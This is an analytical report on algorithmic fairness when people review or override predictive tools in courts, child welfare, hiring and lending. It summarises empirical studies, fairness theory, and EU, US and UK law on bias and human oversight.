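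The results on race are less encouraging. When a lighter punishment was not recommended, judges were about 3 points less likely to give one to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same score and recommended sentence. In the courts that responded most to the tool, racial disparities grew after it was introduced. Across the state, disparities did not clearly change, but the data could not rule out an increase of up to 12% in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. The estimate of 3.7 points under full compliance is also uncertain, because it did not hold in every version of the simulation.

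In a later study of Virginia sentencing, Ho found that judges disproportionately denied low-risk Black defendants alternatives to jail, according to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*. Stevenson and Doleac had found no significant racial difference in that group. Ho also found that the tool made judges treat men and women more equally, so the same overrides can be fairer by one measure and less fair by another.

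### Were the overrides better decisions?

A judge who overrides an algorithm might be prejudiced or might have noticed something important. To tell which, researchers need to know whether the override led to a better outcome. This is difficult in bail cases because researchers can't observe whether a defendant whom the judge kept in jail would have missed court if released.

One way round the problem is to compare judges, because courts often assign cases more or less at random and so different judges see similar defendants. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of 100 defendants, and 9 of them miss court or commit another offence. A lenient judge releases 90 of 100, and 18 do. If the lenient judge released everyone the strict judge would have released, the other 30 people account for 9 failures, a rate of 30%. Researchers can use this rate to estimate what the people the strict judge detained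 would have done, and then test whether the algorithm would have had fewer failures if it had released the same number of people.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) developed methods for comparing judges with an algorithm despite these missing outcomes. Their data came from one US city, starting in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

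This is the strongest evidence against letting every official override freely. It is limited to one city and measures decisions by whether they correctly anticipate misconduct before trial. That is a reasonable standard for bail, which is meant to get people back to court and protect the public, but not for sentencing.

In an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, by contrast, a risk assessment had little overall effect on a judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. Kosuke Imai and colleagues had the judge see the assessment in a random half of about 1,900 first hearings. This makes the experiment the most reliable of the court studies for showing what the assessment itself changed. The assessment also had little effect on racial differences, though it may have widened an existing difference between men and women. A later analysis by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that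 the recommendations did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate, and that the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge.

The two findings are compatible, because the tools were different and a single judge might belong to the capable minority that Angelova and colleagues found. An experiment in one courtroom can't show how common such judges are.

### Child welfare in Allegheny County

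The most favourable evidence for overrides comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone phones to report that a child may be in danger, software scores the case from 1 to 20 using the family's public records. A call screener then decides whether to send an investigator.

For a time, a software fault gave some of the model's inputs the wrong values, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, used this fault to test whether screeners followed the scores blindly. Screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could often have noticed that a wrong score didn't fit the case without knowing about the fault, because they had heard the caller's account and could look at the family's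 records themselves.

The study shows that people can catch individual errors, but not that they can catch a slight bias against a whole group.

In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues studied racial disparities using four years of screening decisions and interviews with the screeners. They estimated that if the county had relied on the algorithm alone, the share of reports it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With screeners making the decisions, the difference was 9 points. The screeners said they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for what the algorithm couldn't take into account.

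The county objected that the research was hypothetical because screeners could always override the tool, but the study was testing that power, so the objection does not undermine its conclusion about the screeners. The 20-point gap never happened, though, and its size depends on the rule the researchers used to turn scores into decisions. A bigger limitation is that a smaller gap does not prove the decisions were better, since an unnecessary investigation can frighten a family and a missed one can leave a child in danger. To judge the overrides, the county would also need to know how many children in each group came to harm after a screener decided not to investigate.

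### Recruiters in Denmark

Recruiters have more freedom than judges or screeners because they can ignore an algorithm's suggestions and look for candidates elsewhere. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, software recommends 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters can check this list before searching the database, or skip the list. The study covers 58,765 jobs between April 2023 and July 2025, for which recruiters contacted about 1.35 million candidates.

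Kaya and Bogers divided the selection rate for women's CVs by the rate for men's, so a ratio of 1 would mean demographic parity. To represent the AI acting alone, they took as many candidates from the top of its list as the recruiter contacted for each job.

| Candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Top of the AI's list, with no recruiter involved | 0.699 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
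| Contacted by recruiters who checked the list | 0.854 |
| – from the list itself | 0.791 |
| – from their own searches afterwards | 0.876 |

Recruiters clearly chose a more balanced set of people from the list than the AI's ranking would have given. Kaya and Bogers also conclude that combining people and AI is better than either alone, but the evidence for this is weaker. They report an advantage of 0.063 over recruiters working alone, but their averages differ by only 0.041 (0.854 − 0.813). The larger figure matches a different comparison, between 0.876 and 0.813.

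Even the smaller difference may have little to do with the AI, because recruiters chose which jobs to use it for, often based on the industry and how hard the job looked. In the jobs where they checked the list, the top of the list had a ratio of 0.710 before they did anything. The average for all jobs was 0.699, so the ratio for the jobs where they didn't check it must have been lower, at roughly 0.68. That difference of about 0.03 could account for most of the 0.041. Jobindex could settle the question by hiding the list for a random selection of jobs.

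The recruiters also worked under unusual conditions, because Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos, birth dates and sex from them. In 2021 it also stopped asking new users for their sex, so Kaya and Bogers inferred the missing information from first names. A recruiter who can't see that a candidate is a woman has less opportunity to discriminate against her. Kaya and Bogers think the algorithm may have learned its bias from earlier years, when recruiters could see names and photos. So the study tested case review combined with hiding these details, and the recruiters might have done worse if they had seen them.

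The ratio also depends on what jobs employers advertise. It compares women and men in the whole database, whether or not they are qualified, so a month with many vacancies for electricians would lower it. But among people with CVs in the same field, recruiters still favoured men in about 85% of the 87 job categories. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians and 0.73 in childcare, where most of the CVs are women's. Recruiters favoured women among executives and board members, where the ratio was 1.39.

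Jobindex doesn't know whom employers eventually hired, so the study can't show whether the more balanced lists led to more women getting jobs. There was no sign that more balanced lists reduced candidates' interest, and jobs with such lists got very slightly more positive replies.

Mallory Avery, Andreas Leibbrandt and Joseph Vecci ran two field experiments on the use of AI in technology recruitment. In the first, women were more likely to complete an application, relative to men, when they knew that AI would assess it. In the second, evaluators who saw only the applications rated women lower than men, but this gap closed when evaluators also saw the AI's scores. The experiments didn't measure how applicants would have fared in the job. The results also depended on the quality of the tool, though the researchers calculated that only a tool substantially biased against women would have left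 fewer of them among the top applicants than there were without AI.

### Why overriding helped in some places

Having relevant information that the algorithm lacks seems to matter a great deal. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the best judges made more use of such information, while the others were more likely to overreact to striking events. A call screener who has just heard a teacher describe a child's injuries has relevant information of this kind, but a bail judge with a few minutes for each case may know little beyond the charge and the defendant's appearance.

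More time may help for the same reason. When Jobindex recruiters searched without the AI, the ratio was 0.687 for the candidates who appeared on their screens, 0.693 for those whose CVs they opened and 0.813 for those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers think that closer attention made the choices fairer and that heavy workloads explain why the ratio varied from month to month. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not measure how long recruiters spent on each candidate, and a recruiter who opens a CV also learns more about the person.

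Judges get misleading feedback. If they release someone who commits a crime, they may read about it in the newspaper, but they never find out that someone they detained would have caused no trouble. Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who commits a crime has worse consequences for them than detaining someone unnecessarily. More public scrutiny does not correct this. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Soon afterwards, the judges went back to following them about as often as before, and misconduct before trial hardly changed.

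Recruiters at Jobindex can at least see how many candidates respond positively. When they used the AI's list, their choices became more balanced over the 27 months, and Kaya and Bogers suggest that they were learning the AI's weaknesses. But the top of the list also became more balanced, even though nobody retrained the model, so the candidates in the database may have changed.

The rules about overriding also matter, though some have little effect. Virginia judges must explain in writing any sentence outside the guidelines. But the tool only added a lighter option to what the guidelines already allowed, so a judge could ignore its recommendation and send a low-risk person to jail without giving a reason. *Judging Risk* found that Virginia judges varied widely in how they used the tool and disagreed about whether they should use it at all. Such variation can produce a racial gap by itself,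 as it did in Kentucky. At Jobindex, where all recruiters used the same search software and could not see names, differences between recruiters explained only 2.7% of the variation in how balanced their choices were. In Allegheny County, screeners needed a supervisor's approval to override a score but still rejected wrong scores, so requiring approval need not prevent good overrides.

The effect on bias also depends on the direction of the people's and the algorithm's biases. Allegheny's screeners roughly halved the gap between groups that their algorithm would have produced, while Kentucky's judges nearly tripled the gap from theirs. In Amsterdam, the first model and the caseworkers were biased in opposite directions, so overrides might have cancelled out some of the bias or replaced it with another. An organisation can find out which effect overrides have only by comparing the gaps between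 groups before and after people step in.

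## What happens when a fairer model advises a biased decision-maker?

When an organisation makes its model fairer, its decisions may not become fairer by the same amount, because a prejudiced reviewer can undo the improvement. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) studied this with a mathematical model of a biased person who makes the final decision with the help of a prediction. They showed that leaving group membership out of the prediction may fail to reduce the final gap between groups, and may even widen it.

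### Hiding group membership from the model

To see how this can happen, it helps to ask what the reviewer knows. Suppose the reviewer sees the model's score and the applicant's group, knows whether the model took group into account, and has a prior belief about how the groups differ. A reviewer who thinks the score left out something relevant will adjust for it:

final assessment = model's score + what the reviewer thinks the score left out

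In the simplest case, the employer finds that its model has learned to take 5 points off everyone in Group B. It deletes the group column, and the deduction disappears. But the reviewer believes Group B is weaker and knows the deduction is gone, so the reviewer takes off the 5 points instead, and the final gap stays the same.

Removing people's group from the model's data can widen the gap if the model needed it to score them correctly. Suppose two applicants, one from Group A and one from Group B, both deserve a score of 60. They take a test that understates Group B's ability by 8 points, so they get 60 and 52. A model trained on equal numbers from both groups, but without data on group, learns only that test results are 4 points too low on average. It adds 4 to everyone's result and scores the two applicants 64 and 56. A model with that data adds 8 points for Group B alone and scores them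 both 60.

The reviewer then takes 5 points off the applicant from Group B, unless the reviewer trusts that the model has already accounted for group:

| Model | Reviewer | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores group | Knows this | 64 | 51 | 13 |
| Corrects for the test | Trusts the correction | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Corrects for the test | Doesn't trust it | 60 | 55 | 5 |

The model that ignores group gives the worst result here, but this depends on several assumptions, including that the test and the reviewer are biased in the same direction. If the test instead overstated Group B's ability by 8 points, that model would score the applicants 56 and 64. The reviewer's deduction would then lower the second score to 59, leaving a gap of only 3 points.

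The harm from hiding group membership from the model also depends on the reviewer being wrong about the groups. A reviewer who knew about the flaw in the test could correct the scores of 64 and 56 by hand, and hiding group membership would then do no harm.

The gap also falls to 0 only if the reviewer's bias is a mistaken belief that better information can correct. A reviewer who dislikes Group B will take off points whatever the model does. Even a mistaken reviewer has to be convinced, and announcing that the model is fair may not be enough. In the European Commission's experiment, professionals followed the fair model no more often than the discriminatory one.

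### Following the advice for one group only

A reviewer can also widen the gap without changing any scores, by accepting good advice for one group and ignoring it for the other. Suppose a loan officer working alone approves 60% of the people in Group A who would repay and 50% of those in Group B. The bank introduces a model that recommends approving 70% of such people in each group, so it satisfies equal opportunity. If the officer follows it only for Group A, the approval rates become 70% and 50%, and the gap doubles from 10 to 20 percentage points.

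A model that recommends 55% in each group can't be misused in this way. If the officer follows it only for Group A, the rates are 55% for Group A and 50% for Group B. If the officer follows it only for Group B, the rates are 60% and 55%. The gap shrinks to 5 points in both cases.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023), in *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, worked out when advice is safe in this sense, whichever parts of it people follow. For every type of applicant, two conditions must hold:

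model's rate for Group B ≥ officer's rate for Group B

model's rate for Group A ≤ officer's rate for Group A

Here Group B is the group that the officer treats worse overall. The model's gap must also be no larger than the officer's, because otherwise the model could favour Group B by more than the officer favoured Group A.

To stay safe in this way, the model can never recommend more people from Group A than the officer would approve, even if the officer is wrongly turning good applicants away. In the example, it protects Group B partly by making Group A worse off. If the officer already treats the groups equally, the only safe advice is to repeat the officer's own decisions.

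Ge and colleagues also proved that a model sometimes can't be safe, more accurate than the person, and fair on its own at the same time. They suggest giving up the model's own fairness if necessary. An auditor who tested only the model might then reject one that would have made the final decisions fairer.

To see how much this matters, the researchers used Virginia court records to estimate how 170 judges sentenced people before the state introduced its risk tool, and how often they followed the tool afterwards. They then simulated other tools. The most accurate one made 54% of the judges less fair. The most accurate tool that satisfied equal opportunity made decisions fairer on average, but still made 14% of the judges less fair. The safe version made only two judges less fair, and only slightly. The judges whose fairness fell most tended to follow lenient advice more often for white defendants.

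The simulation assumes that judges would follow a new tool in the same way they followed the old one. For the safe version, the researchers built separate advice for each judge from that judge's past decisions. Two identical defendants could therefore get different recommendations because their judges had different habits in the past, which a court would find hard to defend.

### When better predictions help a prejudiced person

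So far, the model's advice has been either biased or useful for only some of the people it covers. In *Can Unbiased Predictive AI Amplify Bias?*, Khan (2023) argues that an unbiased model can increase discrimination just by becoming more accurate.

In Khan's example, a lender's software predicts each applicant's risk of default. Its errors are random and affect all groups equally. Loan officers turn down white applicants with a predicted risk above 50%, but they add 10 points to the predicted risk of minority applicants, so they turn down minority applicants with a predicted risk above 40%.

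A minority applicant with a true risk of 45% qualifies for the loan by the standard for white applicants, but the officer's penalty puts them over the limit. If the predictions are rough, the software may wrongly score this applicant at 38%, and the officer will approve the loan. Khan calls this being "saved by randomness", and it happens less often when the software is more accurate.

The table shows what happens if the typical error (the standard deviation) falls from 10 points to 2.5:

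| True risk | Minority applicants approved, rough predictions | White applicants approved, rough predictions | Gap, rough predictions | Gap, precise predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 84% | 98% | 14 points | 0 points |
| 45% | 31% | 69% | 38 points | 95 points |
| 60% | 2% | 16% | 14 points | 0 points |

Precise predictions are much worse for minority applicants in the middle row, but they remove the gap in the other two. If applicants were spread evenly across risk levels, these changes would roughly cancel out. Overall discrimination can rise if many applicants have a risk between 40% and 50%, and fall if most are well outside that range.

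The argument assumes that the officers' penalty stays the same when the software improves. Khan argues that this is reasonable in the short run because officers often don't know how a model works, may not realise that it has become more accurate, and get little feedback. Over time, officers who were merely mistaken about minority applicants might come to trust the predictions and reduce the penalty, but officers who disliked those applicants would not have this reason to change.

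Khan's paper is purely theoretical, and the best direct evidence goes against it. In the European Commission's experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues found that people's own preferences influenced their choices no more with a model than without one. But this is a weak test, because the professionals mostly ignored the models, and someone who ignores a prediction can't use it to discriminate more precisely. An average over all applicants could also hide an effect on those near the cut-off.

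If Khan is right, a lender investigating a rise in discrimination might wrongly blame new software and spend months retraining it, when the remedy is to give loan officers less discretion.

### Changing who appears on the shortlist

A recruitment platform can change which candidates people see instead of correcting scores. LinkedIn, for example, has adjusted its search results so that the share of women on each page matches their share of all the profiles that fit the search. A stronger measure is to show equal numbers of men and women.

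In *What You See Is What You Get?*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested such balanced slates on people recruited online. Each participant saw eight fictional candidates for one of 14 occupations and chose four to recommend to a friend. The researchers assigned the candidates' sex at random, so the women were as well qualified as the men. With four women on each slate, an unbiased group of participants would choose women about half the time.

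| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Women among those chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Obstetrician-gynaecologist | 57% | 60% |
| Nanny | 94% | 58% |
| Software engineer | 19% | 53% |
| Plumber | 4% | 50% |
| Urologist | 9% | 47% |
| Dermatologist | 49% | 45% |

Participants showed no significant preference for either sex in ten of the occupations, including plumbing and software engineering. In the other four, they favoured women as gynaecologists and nannies, and men as urologists and dermatologists. The preference for female gynaecologists and nannies came mainly from female participants and persisted even when the researchers changed the slate to a quarter or three-quarters women.

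The evidence of a preference for men is weaker. The result for urologists depends almost entirely on six participants out of 100 who chose no women, when one or two would be expected. With 14 occupations to test, a result like the one for dermatologists could also be due to chance. Not every preference is unfair. Many participants said their friend would want a female gynaecologist, as some patients would.

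A balanced slate works well when the people choosing have no strong preference, because their choices then reflect the slate they see. Participants chose female software engineers roughly in proportion to their share of the slate, whether that share was low or high, so a biased slate would also have led to biased choices. But women make up only 4% of plumbers, so an employer can't put four women on every slate of eight.

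Overall figures can also hide preferences that cancel out. In some occupations, male and female participants had opposite preferences, so an employer whose recruiters are mostly of one sex could get a gap that the experiment's averages don't show.

Changing the order of candidates has similar limits. *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju, 2020) describes a study in which 1,079 people chose workers for shopping, event staffing and moving jobs from lists of ten. Ranking members of the under-represented sex higher generally helped them, especially if their experience was similar to the other candidates'. It helped less in jobs where participants had a persistent preference for one sex. Some participants said they knowingly discriminated against a group in one job and "made up for it" in another, so their choices could look balanced overall even though they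 had treated people unfairly in each job.

### Measuring the final decisions

Testing the model and the people separately may not reveal how they will behave together. In a later experiment, reported in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) showed online participants eight real biographies with the job titles removed. For example, participants had to pick out four surgeons from a set that also included four other physicians, with equal numbers of men and women in each group.

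Some worked alone, while others saw recommendations from either a simple model that counted words or a neural network. The screen looked the same with both models. The researchers measured the gap between how often real surgeons were picked if they were women and if they were men, and did the same for other occupations. In this table, a plus sign means that the gap favours women, and an asterisk marks a gap that is statistically significant:

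| Who chose | Surgeons | Paralegals |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | −6 points | +9 points* |
| Word-counting model alone | −16 points* | +23 points* |
| People with the word-counting model | −16 points* | +15 points* |
| Neural network alone | −7 points* | +11 points* |
| People with the neural network | −3 points | +3 points |

The word-counting model moved people's decisions towards its own bias, but the neural network moved them away from its bias. The network alone and people alone each favoured female paralegals by about 10 points, but when people used the network's advice, the gap was only 3 points. This result could not be predicted from the first and fourth rows of the table. It also doesn't support Khan's argument, because accurate advice seems to have weakened people's preferences.

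These figures are noisy, however. When Peng and colleagues gave people recommendations that a computer had picked at random, the gap for surgeons was 13 points in favour of men, although the recommendations had no significant gap. The researchers tested whether each gap differed from zero but did not test whether the gaps differed from each other.

Peng and colleagues found a clearer difference in how often people accepted bad advice. Participants followed 70–81% of the word-counting model's mistakes, depending on the occupation, and 50–66% of the neural network's. The researchers suggest that people find a word-counting model easier to understand, but participants saw only its recommendations and would have had to work out its logic from those. Whatever the reason, people may respond differently to a new model even if nothing on their screen has changed.

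An employer can find where a gap between groups arises by comparing the model's recommendations with the final decisions. If the model recommends 40% of applicants in both groups but recruiters shortlist 42% of Group A and 31% of Group B, the gap arises after the model makes its recommendations, so the employer should look at which ones recruiters overrode. To find out why the gap arises, the employer can also have recruiters judge a sample of applications without the model. If they choose equal shares of both groups when working alone, the way they use the model is causing the gap.

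Error rates are harder to compare because human decisions can rarely be checked against reliable answers, as *using machine bias to measure human bias* (2024) points out. In medicine, researchers may have to pay a panel of experts to establish the correct diagnosis. An employer could ask a panel to judge a random sample of applications, but the panel might be biased too.

### Dividing the cases between the model and the person

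All these problems arise because a person and a model work on the same case. Instead, the model could decide some cases and a person could decide the rest. The simplest rule is to give the person the cases where the model is least certain, but the person may do even worse than the model on those.

*Predict Responsibly* (2017) proposes a method called learning to defer, which also takes the person's strengths and weaknesses into account. For example, a model might misjudge 30% of applicants with foreign degrees and 30% of applicants with career breaks. A recruiter who knows the foreign universities misjudges only 10% of the first group, but is prejudiced against career breaks and misjudges 40% of the second. The simple rule would send both groups to the recruiter, while learning to defer would send only the applicants with foreign degrees.

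In simulations, this led to fairer decisions than the simple rule when the people were inconsistent, biased or better informed than the model. But the researchers knew how their simulated people behaved. A real employer would have to estimate each recruiter's error rates for each kind of applicant, using the same scarce data that makes bias in human decisions hard to measure.

Carelessly dividing cases between the model and the human can create a new gap between groups. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022), a review of this research, warns that systems designed without regard to fairness may worsen existing biases.

 

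A model is often less certain about a small group because it has less data on it, so it will send more of that group's cases to a person. Suppose the model wrongly rejects 10% of suitable applicants in both groups, and sends 10% of Group A's cases and 40% of Group B's to a recruiter. The recruiter wrongly rejects 10% of suitable applicants from Group A and 30% of those from Group B. The overall rates are:

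Group A: 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 10% = 10%

Group B: 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%

If the model had sent 10% of each group's cases, Group B's rate would have been 12%. The recruiter is just as prejudiced either way, but now affects four times as many people in Group B.

When there are several reviewers, the software can also choose who gets each case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) suggests that it could learn not to send certain cases to a reviewer who is particularly unfair to a group. This protects the applicants, but the employer should also deal with the reviewer, who may treat people unfairly in other parts of the job. The paper adds that showing reviewers the model's score can affect how well they judge cases. Hiding the score would give the employer a more independent opinion, but the reviewer would lose information that might have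 helped.

An employer can try a simpler version without new software by letting recruiters depart from a recommendation only when they have relevant information that the model lacked, such as a conversation with a former manager. There is some evidence for limiting discretion this way. Ge and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that managers who appeared to hire against a job test's recommendations made worse hires on average. But the employer would have to check whose former managers the recruiters call. If they call mainly for applicants from Group A, mainly those applicants will benefit from the exceptions.

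## What does the law ask of developers and reviewers, and do those duties work?

So far, each organisation has chosen whether to correct its model, have people review the recommendations, or do both, but part of that choice is now set by law. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires both for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and welfare. US and British law divide the duties differently, and some of the rules have changed in the past year.

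### Data and oversight in the EU's AI Act

Article 10 sets data requirements for developers, which the Act calls providers. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, developers must examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate steps to prevent or reduce those biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

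Some less prominent duties apply to problems described earlier. Developers have to consider what their data are supposed to measure, which could have exposed the flaw in using medical costs to represent illness. They also have to look especially hard for bias when a system's outputs affect its future inputs, as in predictive policing.

Article 10 doesn't specify how large a gap between groups counts as bias or which measure to use. A developer that equalised error rates and one that calibrated its scores could both argue that they had complied.

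Article 14 covers human oversight, and most of its duties also fall on the developer. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The system must also help reviewers "remain aware" of automation bias. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk, and tell people that it helps make decisions about them.

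Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that remain after a developer has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists those requirements, which include data governance, accuracy and record keeping. The Act therefore treats human oversight partly as a backstop. This order is sensible, but it gives reviewers a hard job, because the bias that remains after a developer has corrected the data may well be a modest gap between groups, which people who read one file at a time are unlikely to notice. A deployer could find that gap by comparing groups as part of its monitoring, but Article 26 doesn't explicitly require the comparison.

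Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the duty on automation bias divides responsibility unevenly between developers and deployers and is hard to enforce. The developer must make it possible for reviewers to be aware of the bias, but the deployer sets their workload. An inspector can check whether a recruiter attended a training course, but not whether the recruiter still remembered it after reviewing many applications. Article 14 also names only over-reliance, not algorithm aversion or selective adherence, although both of these can keep a fair model from producing fair decisions.

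### When the duties start

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

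A developer that puts a system on the market before the cut-off date can generally keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A developer with an old, biased hiring model therefore has a reason not to change it.

An employer can also take on a developer's duties without training a model. If it uses a general-purpose language model to screen applicants, it may legally become the provider of a high-risk system. The original developer then has to supply documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. Such a clause in the terms of use could leave the employer responsible for a model whose training data it has never seen.

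The same regulation relaxed a general duty to train staff. Organisations must now support "AI literacy" but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Reviewers of high-risk systems must still be competent.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

EU privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data that organisations need to compare groups, but the 2026 regulation loosens this restriction. A new Article 4a lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion or health, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Deployers and developers of other AI systems may also do this, though the article does not oblige them to look for bias. The EU made this permission available before 2027 so that developers could prepare.

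The conditions are strict. An organisation must show that other data, including artificial or anonymous records, would not be enough to correct the bias. It must also protect the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once it has corrected the bias or no longer needs to keep the data, whichever comes first.

Each condition protects privacy, but the last two could make bias harder to find. An outside auditor is one of those other parties, so an employer that relies on Article 4a may be unable to hand over the data. A correction can also stop working, as it did in Amsterdam, and an organisation that deleted its data after a successful test would have to collect more before it could discover the failure.

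### When does a person's involvement count?

Article 22 of an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, for example if the person has given explicit consent. Even then, the person can explain their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

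The word "solely" creates a loophole, because an organisation could have an employee click "approve" on every recommendation. Europe's data protection authorities say in their guidelines that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, so a token gesture isn't enough. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts a similar test into law. Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it.

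The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her credit score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. So a developer can't always avoid Article 22 by arguing that a person makes the final decision.

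It is still hard to prove whether a review is meaningful. If a recruiter overrides 2 of every 100 recommendations, the recruiter may be careless or the model may be good. An employer could find out by adding test files whose recommendations it knows to be wrong. If the recruiter corrects only 3 of 20 planted mistakes, the review adds little. The software fault in Allegheny County was an accidental version of this test, and the call screeners did fairly well.

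### New York, Colorado and the case against Workday

US discrimination law mainly concerns the employer's conduct and results, whether people or software make the decisions. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a neutral-looking hiring practice can be illegal if it has an unequal effect on a protected group and the employer can't justify it. This legal theory is called disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it to enforce civil rights laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The order didn't repeal the law, and rejected applicants can still sue.

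New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor compare selection rates by sex and race, and to publish a summary of the results. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool, though the result might help someone sue. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability.

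Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. It covers tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, so an employer can claim to be exempt by arguing that its recruiters give the score little weight. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. Outsiders could not tell which of the other employers were breaking the law and which were exempt. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites this as evidence that the law has had limited effect.

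Colorado nearly imposed a broader duty. A 2024 law would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The state repealed it before it could take effect on 30 June 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the replacement drops both that duty and the requirement for annual impact assessments. The new law focuses on transparency, notice, record keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*.

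Colorado's new law will apply from 1 January 2027 to automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions, unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Colorado has moved from requiring organisations to prevent bias towards requiring them to tell people about the software and give them a human review. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but an applicant who learns that software was involved won't know how it treated other applicants.

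A federal court in California is considering whether people can also hold a developer responsible. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that employers using its screening tools had rejected more than 100 of his applications because of discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not the employer. According to the law firm Maynard Nexsen, the court let the claims proceed because Mobley had adequately alleged that Workday acted as the employers' agent.

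In May 2025, the court in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday speculated that this could mean hundreds of millions of people, but the court wrote that the breadth of the alleged discrimination is no reason to keep them from hearing about the case. According to HR Dive (2026), Judge Rita Lin ruled in March 2026 that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. She dismissed some California claims and one person's disability claim, but let the plaintiffs try again. The California claims were still pending in June, according to *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026).

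These rulings cover who can sue and whom, but don't decide whether Workday's software discriminated. The company denies that it did and says its AI recruiting tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. As the census experiments showed, a model can discriminate without that data if it has good proxies for it. The plaintiffs suggest proxies such as gaps in employment and periods of medical leave. If they win, developers will have a stronger reason to look for such proxies, but employers will still be responsible for their own hiring.

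### Passing liability to the deployer

Britain has no general AI law. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the existing rules "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. The committee found that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, even though those organisations often have less power and money and are not best placed to identify risks or prevent harm. It wants a dedicated AI law, a new regulator, and responsibility placed on whoever can best prevent the harm.

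That principle is sound, but it doesn't always make the developer responsible. A small charity that buys a hiring tool can't inspect its training data, so the developer should answer for a fault there. But the charity, unlike the developer, can see that one manager rejects every woman the tool recommends. A regulator would have to divide responsibility by type of fault, and each organisation would have an incentive to describe a fault as the type the other must answer for. Requiring both to keep records of the tool's recommendations and the final decisions would make these disputes easier to settle.

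### Green's case against relying on human oversight

All these laws assume, to some degree, that involving a person makes a decision safer. Green tested that assumption by surveying 41 policies and guidance documents on government algorithms. Some only forbid fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may disagree with the algorithm, and the strictest require "meaningful" human input. Washington State, for example, allows government agencies to use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only with meaningful human review.

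Green's argument has five steps:

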